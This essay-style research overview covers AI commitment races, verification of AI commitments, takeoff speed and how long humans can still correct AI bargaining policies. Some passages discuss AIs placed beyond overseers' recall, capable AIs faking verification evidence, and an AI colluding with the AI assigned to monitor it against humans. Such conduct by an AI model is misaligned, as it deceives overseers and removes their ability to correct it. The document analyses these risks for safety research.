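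More capable AI might solve these problems, or it might get better at faking the evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification that withstands highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build. Nobody knows whether greater intelligence will help verification more than deception, so a forecast of when AIs will become highly capable isn't enough to predict when they will be able to trust each other's commitments.

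### Being beyond recall

As long as overseers can shut an AI down, retrain it or take away its weapons, its commitments depend on the overseers' willingness not to interfere, and rivals will know this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI.

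An AI could end up beyond its overseers' control without escaping, because they may give up control on purpose. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the automated system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. Perimeter was not intelligent in any meaningful sense, which shows that states have for decades been able to make threats they can't call back without needing advanced AI.

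Overseers can also fail to use their power of recall. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

No one has yet shown that an advanced AI can keep a high-stakes commitment in force while a competent developer tries to undo it. Today's commercial AI agents run on computers whose owners can switch them off. The evidence on this part of commitment ability is thin and mostly concerns much simpler machines, so we can learn more from it about what people are willing to automate than about what advanced AIs will be able to resist.

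### Two demands for 60 percent

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs are contesting a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it, but the other needs time to verify that this has happened. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they discover too late that the demands add up to 120 percent.

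The risk of conflicting commitments depends heavily on how long it takes each AI to verify the other's demand. Suppose each of two AIs would lock in a demand for 60 percent at a random moment within a period of *T* days, unless it had already verified the other's demand, in which case it would settle for the remaining 40 percent. If verification takes *d* days, the demands conflict when the two moments fall within *d* days of each other, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)². Over a 30-day period, that probability is 19 percent if verification takes three days and about 7 percent if it takes one.

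But the period could shrink from 30 days, because the AI that commits first gets 60 percent, which gives each AI a reason to move sooner. If the period falls to ten days, a one-day delay again gives a 19 percent chance of collision. Faster verification lowers that chance only if the delay shrinks proportionally more than the period does.

Both AIs could avoid this problem by making their demands conditional, so that each gives way if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional because its rival might exploit the condition, as in the earlier case of the 90 percent demand.

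Suppose that war leaves both with nothing, that two conditional AIs split the resource evenly, and that a conditional AI accepts 40 percent from a firm one. With A's share first:

| | B firm | B conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **A firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A conditional** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is again a game of Chicken. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B is firm, staying firm gives A an expected payoff of 60(1 − *p*), and being conditional gives 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Staying firm is better whenever *p* is below one in five. A more accommodating condition strengthens the incentive to stay firm. If conditional AIs would accept as little as 10 percent, a firm AI can demand 90 percent, and staying firm is better whenever *p* is below four in five.

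The condition has some use, because war now requires both AIs to be firm, and a worse war makes firmness less attractive. A different kind of condition may work better. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which AIs whose commitments turn out to be incompatible bargain again over how to resolve the conflict, and renegotiation programs work similarly. But any proposal that depends on each AI checking how the other would respond needs a kind of verification that is not yet available.

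### If the ability to fight comes first

Clifton suggests that AIs can start destructive conflicts well before they can design complete successors or inspect a rival's inner workings. If so, early AGIs might be little better than humans at proving their intentions or committing to peace.

There is some reason to expect that AI systems will be able to fight a catastrophic war before they can verify each other's commitments. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while an inspector has to rule out every hidden copy and false report. People can also give an AI weapons long before it understands them. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, while methods for verifying rival AI systems are still prototypes and proposals. But an AI good enough at engineering to fight a catastrophic war by itself might also be good at verification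 research, so the gap might be short. Pressure from rivals could still leave it little time for that research.

If early AIs can't bind themselves, their bargaining policies can still be corrected, which weakens the argument that work is urgent because a race to commit will lock in bad policies forever. But these AIs would also lack tools that could keep the peace. They might fight because neither can prove its strength, or because a declining power can't trust a rising one. In that case the main danger is a war fought while policies can still be changed, and the most useful early work would be on verification and on cautious rules for AIs that humans still supervise. Research on how superintelligences should make commitments could wait a bit longer.

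It would be worse if crude commitments and destructive power came early and verification came late. A threat can be irrevocable without being sophisticated, as Perimeter shows. That order would be the 60 percent example with a very long delay, in which each side can bind itself but can't see what the other has done. The safest order is the reverse, with good verification in place before anyone can make a commitment worth verifying. An AI that nobody believes has less to gain from committing, which limits the danger somewhat, but partial or mistaken belief may be enough to tempt it.

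### Commitment as a dual-use ability

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make binding commitments dual-use, because it removes some causes of conflict and creates others. This is a reason for AI developers not to simply prevent it.

A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now because it can't trust the rival's promise to be restrained later. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War in this way. A binding promise not to exploit future strength could remove the reason to attack. Clifton describes two countries that both want an indivisible holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless it had bound itself beforehand. An AI might also be able to commit to erasing secrets after an inspection, which people can't reliably do.

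The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more believable. A ransomware gang earns more if it can prove that it will restore a victim's files once paid. A state could attach complicated demands to a threat from AI-controlled weapons and leave itself no way to back down. Even a threat that makes sense as a deterrent becomes disastrous if a false alarm triggers it. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments by a few agents might trigger further commitments across a network.

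AIs' ability to read each other's code has similarly mixed effects. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that it could help AIs verify cooperative commitments, but could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about one another. They worry that an AI and the AI assigned to monitor it might cooperate against the humans who rely on the monitoring.

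Clifton argues that a small increase in AIs' ability to make credible commitments might embolden them to make more threats and so increase the losses from conflict overall, even if perfect credibility would prevent wars that come from uncertainty or mistrust. This is a theoretical possibility that nobody has measured in powerful AIs, but it is a reason to favour work that helps cooperative commitments in particular. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping humans involved in the most dangerous decisions, restricting which commitments AIs may make, and designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

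### Signs that each part has arrived

A declaration by an AI that it has bound itself is not good evidence, since it would have a reason to say so anyway. Silence is not good evidence either, because resolving to follow a rule may involve no outward action. Better signs come from what happens when someone tries to change, fake or stop a commitment:

| Part | Early signs | Signs that it has arrived |
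|---|---|---|
| Binding oneself | Companies or governments let AIs control large assets through programs that the AIs can't later amend. AIs train or configure their own successors. | An AI gives itself or its successor a bargaining policy, and the policy survives when new arguments and incentives favour dropping it. |
| Being believed | Businesses offer better terms to AI agents whose software they can attest. Verification devices survive attacks by expert teams with physical access. | Rivals that trust neither each other's chips nor each other's data centres make costly concessions because they have verified an AI's commitment, and skilled attackers fail to fake the evidence. |
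| Being beyond recall | Governments shorten or remove the period in which a human can override an automated weapon. Operators rarely use the overrides they have. | In a realistic drill, overseers with full authority try to cancel an AI's commitment and fail, or a government deploys a system that it has deliberately made impossible to cancel. |

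## When competent help arrives and when human correction ends

An AI that can bind itself may still choose its commitments well if it gets good advice, and people may still be able to replace an AI that chooses badly. The urgency of early work therefore also depends on when people lose the practical ability to change or replace a powerful AI system, and on when advisers good enough to vet its commitments are in use. If the advisers come first, they can point out a bad bargaining policy while people can still correct it. If people lose control first, good advice will help only if the AI is willing to listen and hasn't already bound itself.

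### The end of human correction

Human correction of an AI system has ended once the people in charge can't put a new bargaining policy into force before the old one causes a disaster, or can do so only through sacrifices they would refuse to make. A single irrevocable commitment doesn't end human correction. For example, a company may be stuck with one contract its AI signed and still be able to replace the AI right away.

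An auditor could run a drill to check whether the organisation can still correct its AI. The auditor picks a harmless change to the AI's bargaining instructions, orders it without warning, and times how long the AI takes to start acting on it. Then the organisation switches the AI off for a week and tries to carry on with its staff or an older system. If the managers refuse because a week's outage would ruin them, that is strong evidence that they can no longer switch the AI off in practice.

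Delegation brings forward the date when human correction ends. If an AI drafts offers for a minister to sign, the minister can correct it by not signing. Once the AI makes and accepts offers by itself, officials may learn of a bad policy only from its results. So far, AI companies have delegated much more of the work of carrying out their research than of directing it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026 but rarely used them for high-level planning.

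Human correction can also be too slow. Suppose officials need six hours to understand a dispute, two days to agree on new instructions and a week to test them. Correcting a policy would then take a little over nine days, which is fast enough to fix a flaw found in a simulation but too slow for a dispute that two AIs finish in an hour. Officials could write fallback instructions in advance, such as an order to pause, but a rival that knows about the order may exploit it.

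The more people depend on AI, the harder it becomes to correct. At OpenAI, agents now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and staff use the human-run support channels less. This is hardly a loss of control, but it shows how dependence starts. If the support teams shrink and their skills go out of date, going back gets harder every year. If an army or a power grid came to depend on AI in the same way, it might stop functioning when the AI was switched off.

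Conflict can suddenly end human correction of AI. A war can kill the overseers or cut them off, and it may also make them unwilling to use the control they still have, because nobody wants to switch off their defences while the enemy's are running. So a government that passes the auditor's drill in peacetime might still be unwilling to shut its systems down in the first hour of a crisis.

### The arrival of competent help

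Competent help means human or AI advisers good enough to vet a bargaining commitment before an AI makes it. Such help has arrived when those about to make high-stakes commitments routinely consult these advisers first, get advice in time to use it, and act on it.

To test an adviser, examiners could show it both sound commitments and ones with flaws that experts agree on, such as an unconditional demand for 60 percent when the rival is probably about to make the same demand. The sound ones are needed because an adviser that rejected everything would catch every flaw, but its clients would soon stop consulting it.

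How reliable the adviser needs to be depends on how many commitments it has to vet. Suppose one proposed commitment in 20 would be catastrophic and the adviser catches 90 percent of those. Then one proposal in 200 is catastrophic and gets through. Over 100 proposals, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 percent, if the adviser's mistakes are independent. If the adviser catches 99 percent, that chance falls to about 5 percent. Asking a second copy of the same AI wouldn't help much, since it would probably make the same mistakes.

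### The case for leaving the work to AI assistants

The main objection to working on AI bargaining now is that capable AI assistants will do the research far faster. Suppose people could solve the important problems in five years and AI assistants will work 20 times as fast, so the assistants need three months. If they arrive six months before the first dangerous commitment, they finish in time even if people do nothing beforehand, and five years of human work would save them only three months. If they arrive one month before it, they finish only a third of the work, and starting early could determine whether the problems are solved in time.

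The second part of the objection is that wiser successors will see the problem for themselves. When DiGiovanni's agenda came out in 2026, one reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't figure this out, and added that too few people work on conceptual problems in alignment to explore every interesting side topic. Another critic has argued that a superintelligence has every incentive to be good at bargaining and won't need people to teach it the mathematics. It should also see the danger in making binding commitments early, since its first beliefs about a world full of other agents are sure to leave a lot out.

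DiGiovanni accepts much of this but thinks it is unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will extend to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. This uncertainty is a reason to check whether AIs are learning to reason this way, but only a weak reason to expect that they won't.

### Whether superintelligence would find the problem easy

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues directly that agents in a commitment race have no need to hurry. The post is about superintelligences that are too far apart to meet and that deal with each other by simulation. It identifies only two deadlines, neither of which forces an agent to rush. An agent must choose its commitment before it looks at the other's, and before it has put so much computing power into the decision that the other can no longer simulate it.

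In thought experiments, very simple agents often win by committing immediately. But according to the post, such an agent is either too stupid to have any power or was created by something smarter, in which case others will bargain with its creator.

The post also gives a rule for dividing a pie that keeps small mistakes from becoming disasters. Each side commits to a demand without seeing the other's. If both demand 51 percent, each first takes half. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51, so both end up with 47 percent. Without that extra penalty, a side could demand 70 percent at no risk, because it would get 70 if the other side demanded 30 and 49 if the other side demanded 51, which is no less than a smaller demand would have won.

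Both sides lose much more from larger mistakes under this rule. If both demand *d* percent, where *d* is at least 50, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent. Two demands for 60 leave each side with 20, and two demands for two-thirds leave both with nothing. According to the post, superintelligences will probably guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, but the first AIs able to commit may be much worse at guessing.

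The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy, giving in to anyone who made a rigid demand before they could have known about the exception. This gets the agent a better deal with such people and doesn't encourage anyone to make rigid demands, because it excludes everyone who knew. But if many agents add the exception, those who rush to make rigid demands in ignorance benefit, which restores the incentive to race.

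The argument also hardly applies to two AIs on Earth, because they can't choose when to learn about each other. One can announce a demand, or seize what they are arguing over, while the other is still thinking.

### Policies that answer threats without rewarding them

Another reader of the 2026 agenda expected smart agents with the right decision theory to solve the problem by following a policy like Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers. The reader thought it wouldn't matter if others had committed first, since no rational agent would commit to threatening an agent that follows such a policy. DiGiovanni replied that the rule's old weakness remains, because Bob might have expected a different policy when he made his commitment.

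Even a small mistake about Alice can lead Bob to make an unfair demand. Suppose they are splitting $10, and Alice follows Yudkowsky's rule. If Bob demands $8, she accepts about 61 percent of the time, so he expects $4.90, less than the $5 he would get from an even split. But if Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Alice is a pushover who always accepts $8, the demand is worth slightly more than $5.05 to him, and he makes it. Alice then refuses 39 percent of the time. She could deter him by refusing more often, but this would cause more fights whenever deterrence failed.

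In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky claimed that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the first AGIs would be that rational. Most experts would today describe rationality with a theory that makes an agent a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. An early AGI might learn such a theory from people, or find that it works well in most environments. By the time it could change itself into something better, it might already be in a commitment race.

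Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and believed others were stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general theory. Dai thought the answer might just be that everyone tries to win the race by being as clever as they can. He therefore considers commitment races a fundamental challenge to decision theory. On this view, people still need to work out what an AI should do, as well as how to get AIs to do it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve.

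It is unclear whether Dai's view favors waiting. If able people have made so little progress since 2009, a few more years of human work may not achieve much, which is a reason to wait for better minds. But the same lack of progress makes it risky to assume that early AIs will find the answer. Dai points out that AIs that learn from or defer to people may handle threats only about as well as people do, and people often give in, even to empty threats.

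Kokotajlo is more hopeful. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to do better than people by default. But if a really nasty conflict happens, he thinks there's a good chance it will be because AIs deferred to humans about such things.

### What can wait for AI assistants

Clifton and co-authors accepted in 2022 that aligned assistants could plausibly make this research drastically faster. They still saw three reasons to do some of it now:

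- **Early mistakes.** An intent-aligned AI might lock in a bad commitment before anyone has used AI to work out which commitments are good.
- **Preparation.** People need to learn how to use the assistants, whose advice could corrupt their thinking about bargaining as well as improve it. Clifton and co-authors wanted the research to produce a manual for overseers.
- **Misalignment.** AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much to research on conflict.

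The objection is weakest against the reason about misalignment, because if AI is misaligned, trustworthy AI help never arrives. But this reason mainly supports studying spite and similar preferences, since Clifton and co-authors thought detailed changes to how an AI bargains were less likely to survive misalignment.

They also conceded that the objection should change what people work on. They recommended prioritising how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict, and postponing questions that the assistants could answer later. DiGiovanni similarly leaves some questions to future AIs, such as which attitudes to decision theory would make an AI more willing to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AIs, while ensuring that safeguards like SPIs are in place before it is too late.

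Kokotajlo noted that AIs can put things off as well. An early AI could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile rivals are likely to commit to until it has found a good bargaining policy. This would remove some of the pressure to commit in ignorance, at least until a rival forces it to decide. It would also take very little effort, but the first capable AIs would have to know to do it.

Given these concessions, hardly any of the theory of bargaining has to be finished before AI assistants arrive, as long as the first AIs know when to hold off and their overseers know what to ask them.

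### Whether AI advisers are good enough yet

There is little direct evidence. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that the models of the time were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, although they helped with some tasks. This was an informal impression of models that are now at least eight months old. That summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still building a benchmark for such reasoning. It said that its very limited capacity was holding back the whole SPI agenda, so human experts in the subject are evidently scarce too.

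Among other things, the benchmark would test whether models can tell important objections from superficially plausible ones, find where a complex document conflates two ideas, and reproduce unpublished results about SPIs. Unpublished results make a good test because a model can't have read them in training.

DiGiovanni expects two difficulties to slow the handover of this research to AI. People will struggle to tell which tasks they can trust an AI with when they can't quickly check its answers. AIs may also lack data, context and tools specific to the subject. Researchers can reduce the second difficulty now, for instance by collecting arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws. DiGiovanni worries less that misaligned AIs would sabotage the research, since they should benefit from SPIs too.

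There is some groundwork for measuring such skills. Caspar Oesterheld, who introduced SPIs with Vincent Conitzer, has worked with colleagues on a dataset about decision theory reasoning (2025) and another of rated conceptual arguments (2026). Ratings let researchers score a model when there is no answer key. But the score measures only agreement with the raters, so a model that repeats their mistakes can still score well.

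Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking only for clear blunders. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, a 2026 guide to testing models for commitments and reasoning that might rule out SPIs, takes this approach and roughly describes what counts as unambiguously bad. An adviser that fails such a test isn't competent, but one that passes may still give poor advice in harder cases.

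There is much more evidence about AI research in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which are OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
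|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones in seven months. It also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

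If success varies that much within AI engineering, we can't infer from the average how well the same agents would vet a bargaining commitment. But the figures make it plausible that AI will soon speed up the parts of conflict research that resemble engineering, such as running large numbers of simulated negotiations.

### Whether skill at checkable research carries over

AIs might improve more slowly at judging lasting commitments than at writing code, as with DiGiovanni's wisdom concepts. Developers can train the next model on whether code passes its tests, but lasting commitments have no comparable test.

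An older example of such a gap comes from December 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on olympiad-style science questions and 25 percent on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. These scores show that AI can succeed on well-defined problems before it succeeds on open-ended ones, though the model is a year old and its scores don't show what AI can do now.

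Part of bargaining research is checkable, however, as Duclaux and colleagues' library of proofs shows. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions fit the real world. For example, DiGiovanni and co-authors proved in 2024 that agents would each choose to use the same SPI under certain conditions, one of which is that they choose their commitments independently. An AI may be able to check that proof in minutes, but whether rival AIs will choose independently depends on politics, engineering and the AIs' beliefs. An adviser that misjudges this could recommend a disastrous commitment even though the proof is correct.

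On the other hand, an adviser can be useful without solving bargaining theory. Seeing that a plan is premature is often easier than finding the right one, and in many cases the best advice will be to wait and find out more. Current models may already be able to give that advice. DiGiovanni's agenda includes a test of whether models facing a high-stakes decision look for relevant information before committing when they have the time and tools to do so. Advice to wait is much less helpful when a rival is about to commit, and an AI in that position needs an adviser that can say which commitment to make.

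## How fast and gradual takeoff change the time for correction

An AI whose rival is about to commit needs an adviser that is already good. Takeoff speed affects how long people have to prepare one and to correct bad policies before then.

Takeoff speed is measured by the calendar time between two levels of AI ability, so a forecaster has to specify both. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses two levels from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A "superhuman AI researcher" fully automates AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. Other forecasters look at how fast economic output grows or what share of AI research AI does.

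These measures can differ widely. A company might get from the first of Lifland's levels to the second in three months while the economy takes years to catch up, because people have to build factories and change how they work. Takeoff would then look gradual in output figures long after AIs had started bargaining over serious matters. The share of research that AI does can instead make takeoff look faster than it is. If AI does 90 percent of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes at most ten times as fast, and more slowly if it also has to wait for computing power. None of the usual measures directly tracks the interval that matters for bargaining, which starts when AI systems are capable enough for people to see how they bargain and ends when people can no longer correct them.

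Researchers have long disagreed about how fast takeoff would be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability within days or even hours. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected a more continuous rise. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history. In 2023 Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, gave a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

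### How many rounds of correction fit

Takeoff speed need not change the order in which AIs gain abilities. AIs could learn to hide a weapon before they learn to prove that they have none, whether takeoff lasts five months or five years. But a slower takeoff gives people more time to act after AIs gain the first ability and before they gain the second.

A round of correction might consist of running simulated disputes, noticing a problem in how the AI bargains, agreeing on a remedy, retraining the AI and testing the result. Suppose each round takes two months and has a 20 percent chance of finding and fixing a particular flaw. Two years allows twelve rounds, and the flaw has about a 7 percent chance of remaining after all of them. Four months allows only two rounds, which leaves a 64 percent chance that the flaw remains, and six weeks is too short to complete one.

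If progress accelerates, most of the rounds come early. Suppose AI ability, on some scale, first doubles in six months, and each further doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about 27 months, an average of 2.7 months each. But the tenth takes less than four weeks, and from the sixth onwards each doubling is over before people can complete one round. Commitment ability probably arrives late in such a sequence, so the average pace overstates how much time people will have to deal with it.

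AI can shorten the rounds too. In the earlier example, officials took a little over nine days to correct a policy, including a week of testing. If AI makes the testing ten times faster, the correction takes about three days. Most of the remaining time is the officials' discussion, which further progress in AI won't shorten much unless they let AI decide for them.

A fast takeoff can sometimes change the order of events, because AI may speed up some steps much more than others. The RAND plan for verifying agreements requires sensors and network taps in data centres, and governments willing to allow them. AI may speed up designing the sensors far more than installing them or negotiating access. In a gradual takeoff, verification might be ready before AIs can make binding commitments. A fast takeoff is more dangerous in this respect, because AIs might be able to make such commitments while governments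 are still negotiating access.

### Two clocks

AI systems may learn, deliberate and make commitments much faster than human institutions do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If so, during a two-week government review they complete work that would otherwise take them 20 weeks.

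Whether a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a gradual one depends on whether the risks grow with calendar time or with AI progress. Border incidents and false alarms, for instance, might draw AI systems into a war at roughly the same rate per year whatever stage AI has reached, so a fast takeoff leaves less time for this to happen. Other risks come with each new generation of AI, which may have new weapons and new ways of binding itself. The risk from a generation may be the same whether it lasts a week or a year, in which case a faster takeoff doesn't reduce the risk but does limit what people can do about it.

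The earlier example with one dangerous dispute per decade, and an average of a year to correct a bad policy, shows how much this matters. Suppose the danger lasts until the end of takeoff, when competent help arrives. If *T* is the length of takeoff in years, the chance that war comes before correction is

*h*/(*h* + *r*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *r*)*T*)),

where *h* is again the yearly rate of dangerous disputes and *r* the yearly rate of correction. For a four-year takeoff the chance is about 9 percent. Now shrink the takeoff to three months. If disputes still arise once a decade, the chance falls to 2 percent. But if the number of disputes depends on AI progress, takeoff brings just as many of them in one-sixteenth of the time, and the chance rises to 29 percent. With nobody correcting anything it would be 33 percent, so in this fast takeoff the people in charge might almost as well not be there.

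Real dangers depend partly on calendar time and partly on AI progress. A faster takeoff takes less calendar time, but this reduces danger only if something makes the world safer when takeoff ends. If badly designed AIs keep running things afterwards, disputes will keep arising. The lock-in argument is mainly about dangers that grow with AI progress, because it concerns the commitments AIs become able to make.

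A commitment race may not follow the calendar even loosely, because "first" and "later" in *The Commitment Races problem* refer to each agent's own subjective timeline of learning about the others. Two AIs might go from knowing nothing about each other to making irrevocable commitments in one afternoon, even in the middle of a ten-year takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives people more time before such a race but doesn't necessarily make the race itself longer.

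One critic of Kokotajlo's argument said that the race to make commitments is in knowledge and understanding, not in time. An agent that can foresee the consequences of a commitment gives up less to make a good one, and powerful agents will usually beat weak ones. The critic added that an agent that can really bind itself should be far more hesitant to do so than people are, because it would lose the freedom to adapt to things it hasn't foreseen. Kokotajlo accepted that the race is in knowledge as well as in time, but denied that more knowledge means more power. If an ignorant agent commits to fighting unless it gets its way, a well-informed but cowardly agent will work this out and give in.

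If the critic is right, speed matters less, because AIs would get better at choosing commitments as they got better at making them. Kokotajlo replies that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its rival might only learn sooner what it has to submit to. His reply works for agents that choose purely by consequences, but only if less capable rivals can also bind themselves. He expects competition to outweigh much of the hesitation to commit.

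### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

By most measures, AI is improving faster than it was three years ago. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need for them. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR previously estimated that this length doubles every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). For more recent models, it doubles about every three and a half months (tenfold growth a year).

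One of the four metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. Epoch derived it from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. Skill at vetting commitments might similarly lag behind headline measures of AI capability.

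The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a METR investigation inside Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, reports its finding that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the investigators gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. They think AI itself caused most of the speed-up, but outsiders can't check their reasons because Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

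Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold to produce this result. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if only the algorithms improved faster, they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Since researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that they have sped up roughly tenfold by now. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weighting.

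The speedup at Anthropic may have a more ordinary cause than AI-assisted research. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's public models show a similar break only in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a further acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the most advanced models should now be improving at about four times the old pace, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit a year later from large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. METR's redacted evidence may show whether AI-assisted research contributed to the speedup, but the public trend lines don't.

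OpenAI's own figures appear to show a sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published a record of pretraining loss, which measures, before any reinforcement learning, how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or about seven times as fast.

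This doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The recent fall in loss may partly reflect catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same kink in the chart without any help from AI.

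In December, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A company could therefore speed up a takeoff through better reinforcement learning without changing its loss curve.

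The doubling seems fairly well established, but its cause seems much less certain. The cause matters more than the exact rate in determining how much time people have to correct bargaining policies. A one-off improvement in training would leave them with about half as many rounds of correction per step of progress, but that number could keep shrinking if AI is driving its own improvement.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

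Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI might soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress might then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop strong enough to speed up over time even with a fixed amount of computing power.

Davidson breaks the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks capability increases the supply of labour much more than he used to believe. His view of how labour affects total effort has changed less. A doubling of progress rules out a shortage of experiments preventing any speed-up at the start, but the shortage could still slow progress later. If progress sped up partly because new methods like reinforcement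 learning made it easier, then a given amount of effort produces more progress than he thought. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

Takeoff might also be slower because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. If computing power stops growing, researchers lose part of the benefit such discoveries seemed to bring, so past progress makes the feedback loop look stronger than it is. The size of this error depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson guesses that they measure it every few months, and scale changes little in that time, so he expects the effect to be small. He wants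 companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

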